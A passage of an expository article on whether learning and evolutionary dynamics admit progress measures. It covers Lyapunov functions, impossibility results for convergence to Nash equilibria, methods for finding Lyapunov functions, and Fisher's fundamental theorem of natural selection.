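| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If both players choose A, the row player earns 1 and would also earn 1 from C. The row player can therefore shift probability from A to C without loss, and the column player still has no reason to move. Once the row player has reached C, the column player can shift from A to B in the same way. Further shifts take the players from (C, B) through (B, B), (B, C) and (A, C) back to (A, A). Every point on this six-edged loop is a Nash equilibrium, and there are no others.

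The loop surrounds a hole, but the space of all strategy pairs has no hole. Milionis and colleagues use a topological invariant, the Conley index, to show that this mismatch prevents a continuous rule from drawing the whole space onto the loop. A simpler, related argument shows that nobody can pull a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it if every point of the rim stays fixed. So if the loop is an attractor, play from some starting points must stay away from it forever.

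*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this result depends on a strict definition of convergence. The paper's weakest definition requires only that play from every start approaches some Nash equilibrium. A stronger one adds a Lyapunov function that falls at every state outside the equilibria. The result applies only to the strictest definition, which also requires this function to take the same value at all equilibria in the same connected set, such as the loop.

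Under the weaker definitions, a convergent rule exists in every game. One such rule moves the state straight towards a chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. The distance to the chosen equilibrium is then a Lyapunov function, so even the game in the table has a progress measure. In that game, the distance also falls at many states where Conley's function stays constant. These states are off the loop of equilibria, but they are chain recurrent because nudges can carry the state around the loop and back out to its start.

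Milionis and colleagues extend their theorem to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by switching. These equilibria form a thickened loop that still has a hole. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the obstruction holds for ε up to about 0.09, a limit found numerically. It also holds for all games close enough to the one in the table, so it does not depend on exact ties between payoffs. But the theorem requires the chain recurrent set to equal the entire set of approximate equilibria. A rule that always ended at a single exact equilibrium would not meet this requirement, even though most users would be happy with it.

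### The cost of a convergent rule

The game in the table is degenerate, which means that exact ties give some strategies extra best responses. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have a finite, odd number of equilibria. For these games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets even the strict definition. It moves the players' strategies towards a chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the players' total gain from switching to best responses, which is exploitability extended to general games. The speed is zero at every equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

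Writing down this rule requires finding an equilibrium first. Linear programming does this efficiently in two-player zero-sum games. In general games, the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast algorithm.

Biggar and colleagues ask whether a convergent rule could instead be quick to compute at each step, even if it needed a huge number of steps. This is almost certainly impossible for rules that head straight to one equilibrium, because computing a single step gives the direction of travel, and therefore a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so if the steps were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD would be easy. They also study a rule that divides the strategy space into regions and steers play towards a different equilibrium in each. If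 its steps were quick to compute, there would be a fast randomised test of whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and hence fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists think possible.

Their most relevant theorem for progress measures applies to any convergent learning rule. If both the rule and a Lyapunov function for it could be computed efficiently for every game, finding an equilibrium would be a local search, in which each step improves a score until no further step helps. That would place PPAD inside PLS, the class of problems that such searches solve, and most complexity theorists believe it isn't. An efficient learning rule that works in all games and has an efficiently computable progress measure is therefore unlikely to exist.

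This leaves open whether an efficiently computable rule could converge without an efficiently computable progress measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that it could not, unless PPAD problems are easy, but they also show why a proof may be hard to find. Many such proofs treat the rule as a black box and extract a solution from its outputs on a modest number of queries. This method can fail because a convergent rule may return only outputs that could have been computed without querying it. These results concern all games together, so they don't rule out an efficiently computable rule and progress measure for a particular class, such as zero-sum games.

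### Local equilibria in differentiable games

In games between neural networks, researchers often settle for a first-order Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve its payoff to first order by a small change. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, show that holes cause trouble here too, even in zero-sum games. In one example, two players choose x and y between −2 and 2. One maximizes and the other minimizes

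(x² + y² − 1)²(1 + y² − x²).

The first-order equilibria are the circle of radius 1 and the point (0, 0). Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic rule can both leave all these points fixed and bring every starting point close to them within a common time limit. They find the same obstruction in a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff, in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and in an open set of games around it. The obstruction never occurs when the payoff has degree one.

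As a corollary, where this obstruction exists, a rule that leaves the first-order equilibria fixed cannot strictly decrease a continuous function at every other point if that function is zero exactly at those equilibria. Any counterpart of exploitability for first-order equilibria would have to be zero at exactly those points, so no such rule can reduce it from every starting point.

The corollary doesn't exclude other progress measures, as the building block of the quadratic game shows. It is an ordinary maximization problem with no opponent, in which the objective

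φ(a, b, c) = ab − ac + bc − b

has to be made as large as possible over the unit cube. Its stationary points form a six-edged loop and the centre of the cube, so the corollary applies. Yet gradient ascent with small steps raises φ at every other point, and φ is a perfectly good progress measure. It escapes the corollary because it equals 0 on the loop and −1/4 at the centre, whereas the corollary concerns functions that score all resting points equally. Ordinary losses with several separate minima and saddle points fail the same test.

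In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) proves that no algorithm can meet two reasonable conditions and also converge in every game. The algorithm should stop only at critical points, where every player's own gradient is zero, and it should avoid strict maxima of the losses, which are the worst places to stop. If a game's only critical point is a strict maximum, an algorithm that meets both conditions has nowhere to stop.

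One way to force convergence is to give up the second condition. Hamiltonian gradient descent changes the parameters to shrink the squared length of the players' combined gradient, and provably converges in some zero-sum games. This squared length then serves as a measure that falls during training. But Letcher notes that the method cannot distinguish minimization from maximization, so a low value may mean that the players have reached the worst available point.

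Many practical algorithms settle into sets of states that contain no solution. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) study a broad class of methods for problems in which one player minimizes a function and the other maximizes it. They prove that these methods generally end up in sets where arbitrarily small nudges can carry the state from any point to any other without leaving the set. Such sets are closely related to Conley's chain components. They also construct two-dimensional problems, very close to the game xy, that have attractors of this kind with no stationary point. Near such an attractor, a Lyapunov function would fall and then level off, as a loss does at the end of successful training, but the players would keep moving around the set.

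### Memory, averages and randomness

The theorems of Conley and of Milionis and colleagues assume that the rule is continuous and deterministic and uses only the current state. Engineers can break each of these assumptions, but doing so doesn't always help.

A method with momentum stores information about its recent updates, which we can treat as part of a larger state. Soleymani and colleagues show that their obstruction still holds with a bounded memory of this kind, provided the memory must end at one fixed value. It also holds when step sizes change over time.

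Measures that accumulate over the whole run are an exception. The recurrence proof works only for a function that returns to its old value when the state returns to its old position, and regret or a running average may not. In rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, the average of all past shares approaches the equilibrium while the current shares keep circling it. A score against stored opponents can also change between two visits to the same state, because the store has grown.

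Using the history in the training rule itself is less reliable. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solve the disc game for an agent that trains against all its past versions. This agent spirals outwards as long as it has not reached the limits of the strategy space, whereas an agent that trains only against its current self moves in a circle.

Random rules are less restricted than deterministic ones. Milionis and colleagues cite a random rule by Hart and Mas-Colell that converges to approximate equilibria with near certainty, even though no player knows the others' payoffs. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, proves that random systems also have complete Lyapunov functions, which are constant on a random version of the chain recurrent set and strictly decrease outside it. As in the deterministic case, the theorem guarantees that the function exists but does not determine how much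 of the space is chain recurrent in a given system.

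## Can such a quantity be computed for a given system?

Conley's theorem guarantees that a complete Lyapunov function exists, but it doesn't provide a usable formula. Building one from the proof would require first finding every attractor, which means already knowing where the system ends up. Theorems about stable systems have the same limitation. Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a suitable function proves stability, and later mathematicians proved that large classes of stable systems must have one. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) points out that these results don't show how to find such a function, and nobody knows a general method.

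Linear systems are an exception. If every path approaches the origin, some quadratic function falls along all of them, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations. For nonlinear systems, checking a proposed function V is easier than finding one. The checker computes dV/dt = ∇V · F, where F is the update field, and checks whether it is negative everywhere except at the resting point. Checking can still be slow. When Alfarano and colleagues gave a standard checker functions they knew were correct, it timed out on 17.4% of them with a ten-minute limit and on 5.9% with a one-hour limit.

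### Sum-of-squares certificates

Sum-of-squares programming lets a computer search for a Lyapunov function V. The user chooses a polynomial form for V with unknown coefficients, and the computer looks for coefficients that make both V and −dV/dt sums of squares. Because a sum of squares is never negative, such a V is never negative and never increases as the system runs.

Take a game in which one player controls x and lowers x²/2 + 2xy³, while the other controls y and lowers y²/2 − xy. If both follow their own gradients,

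dx/dt = −x − 2y³ and dy/dt = x − y.

The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −6y² and 1, so no potential function exists. The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) doesn't always fall either. At (−8, 2), for example, it rises at a rate of 88. Now try V = ax² + by⁴, which gives

−dV/dt = 2ax² + 4(a − b)xy³ + 4by⁴.

If a and b differ, the middle term makes this expression negative for some large values of x and y. With a = b = 1, V is x² + y⁴ and −dV/dt is 2x² + 4y⁴. Both are sums of squares that equal zero only at the equilibrium, so V is a Lyapunov function.

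In larger problems, the computer writes each polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of variables, such as x and y², and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Matching the coefficients of zᵀQz to those of the polynomial gives linear equations for the entries of Q. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, a well-understood type of optimization problem.

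The method needs polynomial dynamics and a degree chosen in advance, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. One is

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y.

Every path approaches the origin, but x can grow a lot first. If y starts at 10, x grows about 800-fold by the time y has fallen to 1. Because this growth is exponential, no polynomial can decrease along every path. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials can either, although log(1 + x²) + y² does decrease along every path.

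Restricting the problem to a bounded region often helps. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a proof that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on such a region if nearby paths approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. If they approach more slowly, even a small region may not be enough. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) constructs a stable cubic system in two variables that has no Lyapunov function expressible as a power series on any region around the origin, however small.

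### Performance estimation

Performance estimation analyses an algorithm on a whole class of problems. In its original form, it finds the worst result the algorithm can produce after a fixed number of steps, using a semidefinite program that grows with the number of steps. *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods* (Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard, 2018) instead uses a small semidefinite program of fixed size to find a Lyapunov function. It considers the class of losses whose curvature lies between two positive constants in every direction.

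The program replaces the unknown loss with the points that the algorithm visits in a few steps, along with the loss and gradient at each. These values satisfy a set of inequalities exactly when some loss in the class could have produced them. The program then searches for a quadratic expression in these quantities that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step for every loss in the class. It uses only the inner products between the vectors, so it does not depend on the number of parameters. Taylor and colleagues prove that the program has a solution if and only if a Lyapunov function of this form works in every dimension.

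This result holds for any number of parameters, but it doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses have directions of negative curvature. The Lyapunov function also contains the distance to the best parameters and the loss at those parameters. An engineer would need to know both values to plot the function during a run, though researchers can prove convergence without them.

Similar methods work for games. Upadhyaya, Das Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods*, present software that tests whether a chosen type of Lyapunov function exists for a given algorithm and class of problems. The classes include monotone games. If G(z) is the list of the players' loss gradients at the joint position z, a game is monotone when

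(G(z) − G(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0

for all z and z′. A zero-sum game meets this condition if the payoff is convex for the player who minimizes it and concave for the player who maximizes it.

The user still has to choose the type of function. In *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization*, Yoon, Suh and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing it in advance. They start from a finished performance-estimation proof and convert it into a Lyapunov function where possible. They recovered several known functions for minimization and two-player problems and found four new proofs.

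The choice of measure matters because familiar ones can rise even when an algorithm converges. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, study the extragradient method, in which the players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and use those gradients to take the real step from their original position. In monotone games with constraints, the gap function, which is exploitability in games like rock-paper-scissors, can rise from one step to the next. Cai and colleagues found that the tangent residual never rises. This is the length of the players' combined update after removing any part that would push them outside their allowed strategies. It depends only on the current position, gradients and constraints, so it can be plotted without knowing the equilibrium.

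The first proof of this used a sum-of-squares program, with a certificate involving a degree-8 polynomial in 27 variables. A simpler proof of degree 2 came later. Attempts to show that the tangent residual falls under a related algorithm, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, were unsuccessful, but a computer search of a family of similar measures found a modified version that does fall. These proofs don't extend to GANs, whose payoffs are usually neither convex for one network nor concave for the other.

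### Changing how distance is measured

Sometimes a simple change of units reveals a Lyapunov function. Sharma (2025), in *Small-Gain Nash*, considers a game in which one player lowers x²/2 + 10xy and the other lowers y²/2 + 0.05xy, so that

dx/dt = −x − 10y and dy/dt = −y − 0.05x.

At (1, −1), the squared distance from the equilibrium rises at a rate of 16.1. The first player reacts 200 times as strongly to the second as the second does to the first, so Sharma gives the second player's coordinate 200 times the weight. The weighted distance V = x² + 200y² changes at the rate

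−2x² − 40xy − 400y²,

which is never above −0.58V. At (1, −1) it is −362. The players' paths are the same as before, but V falls at every point except the equilibrium.

This example contains no real rotation. The function x²/2 + 10xy + 100y² has the gradient (x + 10y, 200(y + 0.05x)), so both players are descending it, with learning rates that differ by a factor of 200. The weighting also works when there is rotation. If the second player's coefficient changes from 0.05 to −0.05, the cross terms in dV/dt cancel and V falls at the rate 2V.

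In general, Sharma's method puts a lower bound on each player's own curvature and an upper bound on the strength of each player's influence on the other. For two players, suitable weights exist if the product of the curvatures exceeds the product of the influences. Here the products are 1 and 0.5, so such weights exist. Because the test ignores the signs of the influences, it can miss contraction that comes from cancellation. The condition is not met in the earlier spiral game, where the products are 1 and 100, even though the ordinary distance always falls there.

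Sharma also tests a game with 64 variables. The ordinary distance can grow, but the weighted distance shrinks at a rate of at least 0.293. This is weak evidence that the method scales, because a rotation of one player's coordinates turns the game into 32 separate copies of the two-variable example. For games in general, the bounds must hold throughout a region of parameter space. Sharma recommends the method for small or highly structured games, but not for all the parameters of a very large network.

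### The landscape and the flux

Physicists and biologists often study systems with random noise, which offers another way to construct a Lyapunov function. Suppose a noisy system runs for long enough to settle into a stable distribution P, which gives the probability of finding it near each state. The landscape U = −ln P is low where the system spends most of its time. In the landscape and flux theory associated with the physicist Jin Wang, the average motion F is split into two parts:

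F = −D∇U + J/P.

Here D is the noise strength, assumed constant, and J is the flux, the steady flow of probability from state to state. *Quantifying Landscape‐Flux via Single‐Cell Transcriptomics Uncovers the Underlying Mechanism of Cell Cycle* applies this split to dividing cells. A cell that only moved downhill would stop at the bottom, so a repeating cycle needs the flux.

*Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* points out that U is not generally a Lyapunov function. However, multiplying U by the noise strength and letting the noise shrink towards zero gives a limit, φ, that never rises along the path the system follows without noise. This limit is the quasi-potential of Freidlin and Wentzell, who defined it through the most likely sequence of random pushes that carries the system from its resting point to a given state. The higher φ is at a state, the more rarely noise drives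 the system there. *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* (Zhou and Li, 2015) shows that a third construction, the decomposition of noisy equations associated with Ping Ao, gives the same function.

With suitable units, the quasi-potential satisfies

F · ∇φ = −‖∇φ‖².

The left-hand side is dφ/dt along the noiseless path, so φ falls just as a loss does under gradient flow. The equation also implies that the rest of the motion, F + ∇φ, is perpendicular to ∇φ and so does not change φ.

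In the spiral game, φ is (x² + y²)/2. The downhill part of the motion is (−x, −y) and the circulating part is (−10y, 10x). Replacing 10 with any other number changes the path but not φ, so φ alone doesn't determine the path. With 0, the players head straight to the equilibrium. With 10, they circle it about one and a half times while their distance from it shrinks to 37% of its starting value. In the game xy, where the players only circle, the downhill part is zero and φ is constant.

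Computing the landscape directly requires estimating a probability for every region of the state space. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has a million cells for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten. *Revealing Physical Mechanisms of Spatial Pattern Formation and Switching in Ecosystems* therefore first reduces a spatial model of vegetation to three variables. *Construction of quasi-potentials for stochastic dynamical systems* (2018) suggests computing quasi-potentials with existing methods for finding Lyapunov functions, which avoids the grid but has the same limits as those methods.

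### Training a model to guess the function

A proposed Lyapunov function is easier to check than to find, so a neural network can be useful even if many of its guesses are wrong. Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to produce a formula for a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. The training required many solved examples, even though there is no known general method for finding Lyapunov functions.

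They got round this by working backwards. They generated a random function V with a single minimum, then built a system around it from a part that moves downhill on V and a part perpendicular to ∇V. They expanded and simplified the equations to hide V. A model trained on a million such polynomial systems solved almost all the unseen systems made in the same way. It also solved 73% of a separate set, made by choosing systems first and then solving them with sum-of-squares software. Adding 300 examples of an easier, related problem to the training data raised the 73% to 83%.

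The harder test used random systems, after removing those that a simple calculation showed to be unstable.

| Random systems | Transformer | Sum-of-squares tool | Best earlier neural tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 11.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 10.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 12.7% | not applicable | 3.5% |

These rates look low partly because many of the remaining systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function. The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-five master's students each had half an hour for three problems and together solved 9.33% of the 75, while the model scored 84% on the set the problems came from. But the model had 50 guesses per system, and existing software could already solve the whole set.

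In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a language model to propose only the terms of V, such as x² or xeˣ, and an optimizer to choose the coefficients. This is easier than asking the model for a complete formula because dV/dt is linear in the coefficients once the terms are fixed. On 600 generated systems, their method found acceptable functions for 326, compared with 141 for Alfarano and colleagues' transformer. Sum-of-squares software found functions for 174, all among the 400 polynomial systems, where the new method found 218. Letting the optimizer choose the coefficients for the older transformer's terms raised its score from 141 to 263, so a large part of the improvement came from choosing the coefficients separately. The acceptance test included numerical checks as well as formal ones, so not every accepted function comes with a proof.

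*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) searches for a formula by global optimization over sampled paths. It criticizes transformer and reinforcement-learning methods for searching only locally.

### From five variables to a neural network

The generated systems in both transformer studies have at most five equations, while a small neural network can have a million parameters and a large language model has billions. Even a general quadratic function of a million parameters has about 500 billion coefficients, and checking whether the function decreases during training would take further work. Faster computers will not make methods that treat every parameter separately practical at this scale.

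Engineers could track a few summary variables instead, but those variables may have no Lyapunov function of their own, even if the full system has one. In the spiral game, x passes through the same values in both directions, so no function of x alone could decrease throughout the run.

A more practical option is to take a quantity from a theorem about simpler games and plot it during training. One candidate is the length of the players' combined update, since training already computes the gradients. If a noise-free measurement rises even once, the quantity is not a Lyapunov function for that training rule. A fall throughout one run does not prove that it is one, because training from a different starting point could cycle.

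## Does natural selection increase any quantity?

By the 1930s, evolutionary biologists were looking for a progress measure. Their main candidate was mean fitness, the average rate at which the members of a population multiply. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Because a variance is never negative, most readers took the theorem to mean that selection never lowers mean fitness. One of them was the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 described evolution as a climb on an adaptive landscape, a surface whose height is the mean fitness of a population with given gene frequencies.

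Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates two claims in Wright's picture. One is that a population is in stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum. The other is that selection moves any other population towards higher mean fitness. Either could be true without the other. Wright knew that a population could get stuck on a low peak, and he thought random changes in small, isolated populations could carry them across a valley to a higher one. Frank (2011), in *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, argues that the importance of these random changes was the main issue in Wright and Fisher's thirty-year dispute.

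### Constant fitnesses

Suppose that a population reproduces without sex and that each type i has a constant fitness mᵢ and a share xᵢ of the population. Mean fitness is m̄ = Σ mᵢxᵢ, and the shares follow the replicator equation

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(mᵢ − m̄).

Mean fitness then changes at the rate

dm̄/dt = Σ mᵢxᵢ(mᵢ − m̄) = Σ mᵢ²xᵢ − m̄²,

which is the variance in fitness. If three types have fitnesses 3, 2 and 1 and equal shares, mean fitness is 2 and rises at a rate of 2/3. It approaches 3 as the fittest type takes over and the variance disappears. In this model mean fitness is as good a progress measure as the loss is under gradient flow.

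### Symmetric payoffs

Fitness often depends on which other types are present. Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff to type i when it meets type j, so that type i has fitness fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ and mean fitness is f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ. Suppose first that both parties to an encounter always receive the same payoff, so aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. The same equations describe the variants of a single gene, known as alleles, in a population that mates at random. There aᵢⱼ is the fitness of an individual with alleles i and j, and it usually makes no difference which parent supplied which. With symmetric payoffs,

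df̄/dt = 2 Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt = 2 Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

which is twice the variance in fitness. The factor of 2 appears because a type that becomes more common changes the average directly and also changes the payoffs of everyone who meets it.

*Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) illustrates Wright's peaks with three types that benefit only from their own kind, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Mean fitness is 3x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃², which has a peak wherever one type has taken over. The type with the largest fitness at the start takes over. From shares of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) this is the third type, so mean fitness rises from 0.69 to 1, the lowest of the three peaks. Gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum in the same way.

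The population does not take the steepest path up the surface if we measure distance as Euclidean distance. With constant fitnesses of 3, 2 and 1, the steepest path would increase the first share and reduce the third by the same amount, leaving the second unchanged. Under the replicator equation, a population at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) changes at the rates (0.17, 0.07, −0.24), so the second share grows too.

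The path is the steepest one under a different measure of distance, the Shahshahani metric, which gives a small change in the shares the squared length

Σ (dxᵢ)²/xᵢ.

A change of 0.01 in a share of 0.01 has length 0.1 by itself, five times the length of the same change in a share of 0.25. Now take any function V of the shares, and let gᵢ be its derivative with respect to xᵢ. Among all small changes of a given length that keep the total share at 1, the one that raises V most has dxᵢ proportional to

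xᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼgⱼ).

If V is half the mean fitness, then gᵢ = fᵢ and this expression is the replicator equation. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) states this result and says that V rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. The division by xᵢ acts like a separate learning rate for each type, so the update can fail the ordinary Jacobian test even though it always moves uphill.

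### The condition for a gradient

Payoffs don't have to be symmetric for the replicator equation to be a gradient climb. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that adding a constant to every entry in one column of the payoff matrix does not affect the replicator equation, because it raises every type's fitness by the same amount. It is therefore enough if the matrix becomes symmetric after we add a suitable constant to each column. This is possible exactly when

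aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = aᵢₖ + aₖⱼ + aⱼᵢ

for every choice of i, j and k. A symmetric matrix meets this condition, and column constants add the same total to both sides. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can pick any type k and subtract aₖⱼ − aⱼₖ from each column j, and the result is symmetric.

The condition is also necessary. We can change the population by replacing some of type k with type i, or some of type k with type j. If a function V exists, its second derivative along these two directions is the same whichever we take first, and writing this out gives the equation above.

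For rock-paper-scissors, let i be rock, j paper and k scissors. The left side adds the payoffs to rock against paper, paper against scissors and scissors against rock. All three are losses, so the sum is −3. The right side adds the three wins and equals 3, so the condition fails. Changing the metric therefore does not turn rock-paper-scissors into gradient ascent, which fits with the closed orbits that its populations follow. With only two types, at least two of the three indices must be equal and the condition always holds, so every two-type game has a function that increases as the population evolves.

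Bratus and colleagues look at what happens to mean fitness itself when payoffs are not symmetric. They split the payoff matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with the Jacobian. Let sᵢ and rᵢ be the contributions of the two parts to type i's fitness. The antisymmetric contributions cancel in the average, so mean fitness depends only on the symmetric part, but both parts move the population. Mean fitness changes at the rate

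df̄/dt = 2 Var(s) + 2 Cov(s, r),

where the variance and covariance weight each type by its share. Mean fitness falls whenever the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance.

One example is a hypercycle, a ring of types in which each helps the next to reproduce. When the strengths of this help are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, mean fitness reaches its maximum of about 0.101 when the types' shares of the population are (0.27, 0.38, 0.35). But the population settles at (0.33, 0.28, 0.39), where mean fitness is about 0.098, so a population that starts at the maximum ends up with lower mean fitness.

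### Moran's counterexample

Mean fitness can fall even when each individual's fitness depends only on its own genes. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a two-gene model in which this happens. The benefit of an allele of one gene depends on which allele of the other accompanies it, an interaction called epistasis. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, list epistasis among the conditions under which the usual reading of Fisher's theorem fails. Birch reports that Moran's population also comes to rest far from any peak, so both claims in Wright's picture fail.

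A simpler model shows the mechanism. Each individual carries one copy of each of two genes, the first in version A or a and the second in version B or b. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, while Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. The population starts as half AB and half ab, with a mean fitness of 1. Individuals then pair at random, and each offspring inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability. Half of the pairs consist of an AB and an ab, and half of their offspring are Ab or aB. These offspring make up a quarter of the next generation, so mean fitness falls to 0.875.

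From here on, selection works against the mismatched types, because they leave half as many offspring. They make up 25% of the population but contribute only 14% to the next round of mating. Mating then creates more mismatches than selection removed, so 32% of the following generation is mismatched and mean fitness falls again, to 0.84. Selection acts on the parents' combinations, but their offspring inherit different ones.

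### Fisher's theorem as a partial change

Fisher insisted that his theorem was exact, yet he also rejected the idea that mean fitness generally increases. He wrote that a function of the kind Wright had in mind "is not a general property of natural populations". In 1972 George Price proposed that the theorem concerns only one part of the change in mean fitness, which makes Fisher's statements compatible. Warren Ewens developed this reading in 1989.

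Frank and Slatkin write the split as follows. Let W̄ be the mean fitness of the current population and W̄′ that of the next generation, and let E and E′ be the environments at the two times. Then the total change is

ΔW̄ = [W̄′(E) − W̄(E)] + [W̄′(E′) − W̄′(E)].

The first bracket compares the two generations in the same environment. According to Fisher's theorem, it equals the genetic variance in fitness (divided by mean fitness in a model with separate generations). The second bracket is the effect of the changed environment, which Fisher called the deterioration of the environment. He expected it to cancel most of the first, because a species could not grow steadily without overrunning the world or shrink steadily without dying out.

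Fisher used both "genetic variance" and "environment" in unusual senses. He assigned each allele an average effect, roughly how much fitness would change on average if we swapped one copy of the allele into an individual. His genetic variance counts only the differences in fitness that these average effects predict. In the two-gene model above, A and a are equally common and do equally well, so swapping one for the other has no average effect, and the same is true of B and b. The genetic variance is therefore zero, and so is the first bracket. Fisher would attribute the whole fall in mean fitness to the environment, in which he included the frequencies and combinations of the population's own genes.

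Frank and Slatkin use this split to explain why average clutch size doesn't increase in many bird species, even though birds with larger clutches appear to be fitter and clutch size is partly heritable. In a model by Cooke and colleagues, clutch size depends on territory, and a bird that is twice as aggressive as average holds twice the average territory. Aggressive birds have more offspring, so aggressiveness spreads. But the amount of land is fixed, so average territory and clutch size don't change. The first bracket is positive, and the second exactly cancels it. A self-play win rate stays at 50% for the same reason.

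Biologists disagree about whether the first bracket is the part of the change that selection causes. Birch writes that Frank and Alan Grafen treat it that way and that Ewens does not. Birch sides with Ewens because selection changes gene frequencies, which can change the average effects of the alleles. When it does, part of the second bracket is also a result of selection. Price thought the shifting standard of fitness was a serious defect, and said that a theorem with a fixed standard would be much more interesting.

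### A prisoner's dilemma

When fitness depends on the behaviour of others, selection can reduce mean fitness at every moment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a population with a share p of defectors, a cooperator earns 3 − 3p on average and a defector earns 5 − 4p. Defectors always earn 2 − p more, so

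dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − p),

and defectors take over from any mixed start. The mean payoff is

(1 − p)(3 − 3p) + p(5 − 4p) = 3 − p − p²,

which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

Fisher's split explains how the mean payoff can fall even though the variance is positive. At p = 0.5, the variance in payoff is 0.5625, and the mean would rise at this rate if each strategy's payoff stayed the same. But each new defector lowers the payoff of everyone it meets, which contributes −1.3125 to the rate, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.75.

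A different quantity does rise, because the game has only two strategies and so meets the gradient condition. This quantity is the mean payoff after subtracting 5 from both payoffs against a cooperator. A cooperator then earns −2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 0 and 1 respectively. The subtraction makes the matrix symmetric without changing how the population evolves. The mean payoff becomes p² − 2(1 − p)², which rises from −2 to 1.

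Two games with the same dynamics can thus have mean payoffs that move in opposite directions. The replicator equation depends only on differences between the payoffs of the types present, while mean payoff also includes any amount common to all those payoffs. The altered mean payoff is a valid progress measure for the replicator dynamics, but it rises as the players become worse off.

### Relative entropy near a stable mixture

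Selection can end with a mixture of types. In the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for food. Two doves share it and earn 1 each, a hawk takes it from a dove and earns 2 while the dove earns 0, and two hawks fight and earn −1 each on average. If h is the share of hawks, hawks earn on average 1 − 2h more than doves, so hawks increase when they make up less than half of the population and decrease when they make up more. Playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable, which means that if everyone did it, a small group of mutants with any other strategy would die out.

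The mean payoff in this game is 1 − 2h². It is 1 in a population of doves and 0.5 at the stable mixture, so the population settles at a point where fewer hawks would still raise the mean payoff. This makes the hawk–dove game a counterexample to the claim by Bratus and colleagues that every evolutionarily stable state is a local maximum of mean fitness. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) repeat the claim in *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems*. The 2017 proof shows that the surface curves downwards at the equilibrium, but not that it is level there. Some models end even further from a maximum, such as one from 1967, cited by Birch, in which a population settles at a minimum of mean fitness.

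What does fall near an evolutionarily stable mixture is relative entropy. If q is the stable mixture and x the current one, their relative entropy is

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/xᵢ),

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Substituting the replicator equation gives

dD/dt = −(Σ qᵢfᵢ − f̄).

The expression in brackets compares the payoff that a player using the mixture q would earn in the current population with the average payoff of its members. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that q is evolutionarily stable exactly when the first payoff is higher in every nearby population. Relative entropy therefore falls near q. If q includes every type, relative entropy falls from any starting population that also includes every type, and the population always reaches q.

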